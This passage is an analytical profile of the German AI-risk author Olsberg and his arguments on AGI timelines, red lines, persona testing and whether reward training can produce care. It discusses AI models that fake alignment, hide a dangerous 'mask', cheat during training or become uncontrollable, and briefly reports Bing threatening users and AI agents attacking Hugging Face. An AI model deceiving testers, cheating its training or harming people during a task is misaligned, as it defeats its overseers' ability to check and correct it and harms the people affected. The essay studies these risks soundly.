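Before *Virtua* came out, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum urged Olsberg to have experts check the book, because publicity about AGI might draw more people into building it. The user said that hardly anyone in politics or industry had known about large language models before ChatGPT. Olsberg replied that the people able to build AGI were already trying, and that Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. He hoped public concern would make safety research "cool" and blindly scaling up models "uncool". ChatGPT's success soon settled most of this argument in his favour by making the technology widely known.

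He also has firm views on how to present the message. In 2025, he drafted posters for a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Commenting on LessWrong as von Wendt, he preferred "will" to "would" and defended the word "close", arguing that most laypeople would call twenty years close. He would rather convince twenty people that the danger is real and urgent than a hundred that it is real but not urgent. This approach may be good advertising, but it is risky for an *Aufklärer*, because readers who took "close" to mean next year may stop trusting him.

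### The book on existential risk and his forecast

In the same discussion, Olsberg mentioned his own German non-fiction book on existential risk from AI, without giving its title. Its chapter on timelines is more careful than the posters. In it, he argues that nobody can rule out AGI or superintelligence arriving soon, and that there are good reasons to think little time is left.

Olsberg's evidence is partly personal, since progress in AI has surprised him even though he took his doctorate in the field in 1988. He also cites Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, who changed his mind about when AI would reach human level. In 2022, Bengio expected this in 20 to 50 years, or between 2042 and 2072. A year later he expected it in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, so the two ranges hardly overlap. An estimate that moves by decades within a year isn't very reliable in either direction,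 so it supports Olsberg's claim that we can't rule out an early date better than it supports any particular date.

The book also includes the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* as one possible path. A short German summary from FU Berlin, also titled *AI 2027*, says the scenario shows how superintelligence could arrive within this decade, with a race for supremacy as one of two possible outcomes. The summary adds that the leading companies themselves expected AGI within about five years. Olsberg made a similar forecast in 2024, when he feared that the critical phase, in which an AI might become uncontrollable, could begin before the end of the decade.

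At the end of 2026, that leaves three or four years. Some German experts doubt that present methods will lead to the phase. In hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026), the neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg argues that machines can't develop real autonomy unless they are rooted in a physical and social environment. A professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute is sure AI won't take over the world, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Potsdamer HPI-Professor ist sich sicher* (2026).

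Von der Malsburg may be right about what today's models lack, but an AI probably doesn't need it to cause a disaster. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies or upbringing, and their developers gave them their task. Olsberg's forecast only requires an AI to pursue an ultimate goal in ways that people can't stop, whether or not it invented that goal itself.

### What he wants governments and companies to do

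Olsberg proposes a middle course between racing to AGI and stopping all work on AI. Companies would stop developing general AI until people understood how to control it, and would put the money into specialised AI such as AlphaFold. He thinks specialised AI could solve nearly all scientific and social problems. On LessWrong he asked a defender of AGI what it could do that such tools and skilled researchers couldn't do together. One suggestion was that it might help find the right questions. Olsberg answered that an AI only as clever as a person would by definition be no better at this than a person, and that a superintelligence might be better but would also be more dangerous.

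His answer overlooks the fact that a company could run a million copies of an AI that was only as good as one researcher. AlphaFold is also an unusually favourable example, because it learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Few problems come with data like that, and it's hard to imagine an equivalent for poverty. Olsberg concedes that general AI is more practical and commercially attractive, so he doesn't expect companies to give it up voluntarily.

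He therefore supports calls for a moratorium, such as the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause never happened. He thinks anything that slows the "race across a minefield" between the big companies helps. He was pleased that Germany had apparently failed to get foundation models, the general models behind chatbots, exempted from the EU's AI Act. The act requires makers of the riskiest general models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But he doubts that this is enough, because nobody understands why a model like GPT-4 makes one decision rather than another. He believes that beyond some level of ability, nobody will be able to predict whether a general AI would become uncontrollable, and that nobody knows where that level is.

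This makes his wish for "red lines" harder to fulfil. He wants research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for an AI to become uncontrollable, so that governments can define limits that no sane person would cross. The necessary conditions are more useful. If an AI can't become uncontrollable without long-term planning, for example, a ban on long-term planning is enough to prevent it, even if the ban also rules out many harmless systems. A sufficient condition only identifies systems that are already too dangerous. Olsberg would apply the lines before release, since he thinks an AI that would be dangerous with internet access is dangerous without it, just as dynamite is dangerous without a flame. Companies would most dislike the safest lines, such as a ban on long-term planning, because planning is much of what makes an AI agent worth paying for.

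### Do Germans ignore the danger, or does it distract them?

In the 2024 interview, Olsberg complained that Germany hardly took the subject seriously, while it was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain. Heil disagreed, pointing out that researchers in technology assessment, the German Ethics Council and various NGOs had studied the risks of AI intensively. He agreed that uncontrollable AI received less attention, and Olsberg replied that he had meant only such extreme risks.

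Since then, Olsberg's complaint has become harder to defend. Hügel's *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar* introduces readers of a German civil-rights organisation to the fear that self-improving AI might displace humans. Autenrieth and Schluchter's *Menschliche Existenz, (Nicht)Nachhaltigkeit & Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) discusses alignment as a subject for media education. By autumn 2026 the topic had reached regional newspapers, as in Lausitzer Rundschau's *Kontrollverlust durch KI* (2026). Guests on the talk show *Markus Lanz* argued about it that October, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent* (2026). This coverage doesn't show that the German government is preparing for an AI takeover.

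Olsberg is no longer the only German author warning about AI. *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (Marischka, 2026) reviews a book on AI and war by the computer scientist Karl Hans Bläsius, who also warns of superintelligence. Bläsius argues that any event whose probability stays above zero will certainly happen some day. This is true if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 63%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk stays below 2%, however long we wait. The argument therefore gives no reason to despair about dangers that people can keep reducing.

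Heil summarised another criticism, from the columnist Sascha Lobo, that AI companies benefit when people worry about speculative future risks because it distracts them from present ones. Olsberg was annoyed that Lobo had called people who warn about such risks "useful idiots". He found it reasonable to distrust Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who warn of a danger while helping to create it. But more than 200 well-known scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and he didn't think business interests could explain that. He wanted to discuss the arguments rather than people's motives.

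Other German critics have developed the charge further. AlgorithmWatch, an NGO, says older industries defended themselves by sowing doubt about the harm they caused, whereas the AI industry floods the debate with potential future risks. The philosopher Mühlhoff, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, asks why the public lets talk of salvation or extinction distract it from the considerable damage AI does now. This isn't a marginal view, since his book, first published in 2025, won a German prize for political books in 2026.

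Olsberg is right that a company's motives don't determine whether a risk is real. But the critics have a fair point that when ministers spend time on extinction, they have less time for problems like unfair hiring software. How much attention one concern takes from the other is an empirical question, and the two don't always compete. Rules for foundation models, which Olsberg welcomed, also help regulators address present harms. And his main demand, an end to the development of general AI, would cost the companies far more than they could earn from the publicity.

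### Would an AI want power, and could people control it?

LeCun's objection that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate is also about motives, but the machine's. He usually traces that wish to our evolution as a social species, which an AI doesn't share. In *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft*, Budrich and Esser (2023) make the related observation that people in the German debate credit computers with human traits, especially bad ones such as hunger for power.

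Olsberg agreed with LeCun that worries about AI depend on the assumption that it might take control. But according to the argument from instrumental goals, an AI could seek control without any urge to rule, just as someone can save money for a house without loving money. LeCun's point about evolution is therefore a good answer to films in which robots hate people, but it doesn't refute this argument. Competition also gives developers reasons to build AIs with open-ended goals, for which the argument is strongest.

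Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argued in late 2023 that AI is easy to control. Developers can read and change every number in a model, whereas parents can't look inside a child's brain or adjust it directly. Training pushes all of those numbers towards the behaviour the developers want, and they can test the result in as many simulated situations as they like. They also argued that a model learns early in training what people value, because the texts it learns from are full of information about human values. If it is well-meaning before it is clever enough to deceive anyone, it has no reason to become deceptive later.

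In a post under the name von Wendt, Olsberg left the technical arguments to people he considered better qualified and asked when optimism is useful. His own career suggests that it is useful when people can recover from failure. He could recover from his failed start-ups, and he was proud of them because he had at least tried. But he thinks people get only one attempt at creating an unstoppable AI. In a comment, he compared it to launching a rocket without steering at Jupiter's moon Europa, where the smallest error at the start makes it miss. He would call an AI aligned if it accepted corrections, like a rocket that people can steer from Earth.

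Belrose and Pope in effect argue that the rocket has steering, so the analogy can't refute them. Their best evidence is that chatbots have become much better behaved since 2023, when Microsoft's Bing threatened and insulted some of its users. People who counted that episode as evidence that alignment is hard should count the rarity of such episodes since then as evidence against it. Their weakest claim is the one about reading models. Developers can see every number in a model but often can't tell what the numbers mean, much as someone can see every letter of a book in a language they don't know.

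### Do tests reach the AI or only its persona?

Olsberg made a technical argument of his own in *Can we ever ensure AI alignment if we can only test AI personas?*. If users only ever talk to a persona, a test examines only that persona, and the results may not apply to others the same model could play. He concluded that it seems impossible in principle to be sure that a sufficiently intelligent general AI will always stay aligned, and asked readers to find the mistake in his reasoning.

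Someone had objected in an earlier discussion that a person who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that role. Olsberg answered that a model plays a slightly different role depending on the prompt, and that anyone can check this by asking it to answer as somebody else. He compared it to a detective story in which the helpful friend turns out to be the murderer. He was worried about future models and didn't expect the current Claude to behave badly.

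The best reply to Olsberg's question came from a reader who partly agreed with him. The reader wrote that the mask that matters is the one an AI wears when it has great power and nobody can check or stop it, and that training and testing behaviour can't give us enough assurance about that mask. But the reader argued that this doesn't make alignment impossible, because researchers might learn about the mask by other means, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a model compute. Olsberg thanked the reader but remained sceptical of interpretability.

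Another reader pointed out that testing isn't enough even for a circuit that divides two 64-bit numbers. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, so a million circuits that each tried a billion pairs a second would need about ten million billion years. Intel learned this in 1994, when a faulty division circuit in its Pentium processor cost it about 475 million dollars. It then turned to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design is correct. Such proofs let engineers be confident about things they can't fully test, but they require an agreed definition of what is correct, like the one for division, and nobody has a comparable definition of good behaviour.

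*Giving AIs safe motivations* offers a more practical approach. Developers first make sure that an AI follows instructions where failure would be harmless, and that it isn't faking. Then they try to make this good behaviour carry over to dangerous situations, using tools that make the AI's reasoning more transparent. This answers Olsberg only if the tools work, because without them developers still can't tell whether the AI is pretending.

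Some researchers would rather choose a good persona than examine what lies behind it. According to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, this works well today because models already have concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless", and a few dozen examples may be enough to steer them toward those concepts. Anthropic appears to have made this its main plan even for superintelligence. The essay calls that risky, since personas may not explain the behavior of much more capable systems. Olsberg's argument has the same gap, because testing the persona will be the wrong concern if future models stop working through personas.

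### Can rewards produce care?

In *What can we learn from parent-child-alignment for AI?*, Olsberg begins with his three sons, for whom he says he would give his life. He doesn't know all their goals, so his goals can't match theirs. He cares about their wellbeing and independence, and would like an AI to care about people in the same way.

Olsberg distinguishes four human motives: the need for safety and food, the need to grow, the need for other people's approval, and love. In his view, a narcissist lacks love. Developers often train chatbots by rewarding them for answers that people rate highly. Olsberg thinks this produces something similar to a narcissist, an AI trained "to be liked" but unable to love. A narcissistic mother acts like a loving parent in public but not at home. Training based only on observed behaviour can't distinguish her from a loving mother, and he thinks it is very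 unlikely to produce real care by chance.

A reader objected that newer models flatter their users less, and that Kimi K2, a Chinese model trained mostly on tasks with checkable answers, flattered them least. Olsberg replied that flattery was a symptom, and that a model that never flattered would still pursue whatever goal training had given it, which would probably not be the goal we would have wanted in hindsight. The reader also noted that people can read a model's written reasoning and examine its internal workings, which no child could do with a parent. Olsberg agreed, but thought the written reasoning was already unreliable and would become useless if developers trained models on it.

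Evolution poses a more serious problem for his claim that training by reward alone can virtually never produce care. It made parents love their children without anyone inspecting their motives, through a process that he himself likens to reinforcement learning. Biologists explain this with Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping relatives spreads if *rB* > *C*. Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is one half for parent and child. A parent's sacrifice can therefore spread the gene if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses.

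Olsberg answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, while developers reward behaviour that people like. This is a good distinction, but it means the difficulty lies in choosing what to reward rather than in rewards themselves. Nobody has found an equivalent of genetic relatedness for an AI, and copying evolution would be a dangerous way to look for one, because evolution also produced parasites.

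Researchers who work on the problem give less extreme odds. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports its author's estimates from the start of 2024, which were a 10 to 15% chance that reinforcement learning would accidentally select misaligned personas, with catastrophic results, and a 5 to 10% chance that scaling up the initial training would by itself cause a catastrophe. Two years later, the author thought that the hardest forms of the problem hadn't appeared yet. Researchers had also found partial remedies. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is allowed, so that it is less likely to learn that it is a cheat in general. This is only a partial answer to Olsberg, because it changes what a model learns from a reward but doesn't give it anything like parental love. Even the lower odds would be unacceptable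 for an aircraft, and he opposes building AGI until someone has a proven solution.

Real care might not be enough either. Many kinds of care grow out of particular relationships, according to a presidential column of the Association for Psychological Science, and Olsberg admits that he would die for his sons but probably not for a neighbour. An AI looking after billions of people would constantly have to choose between them. Olsberg has no solution for this, but he loves his children more than himself, which gives him some hope that alignment is possible in principle.
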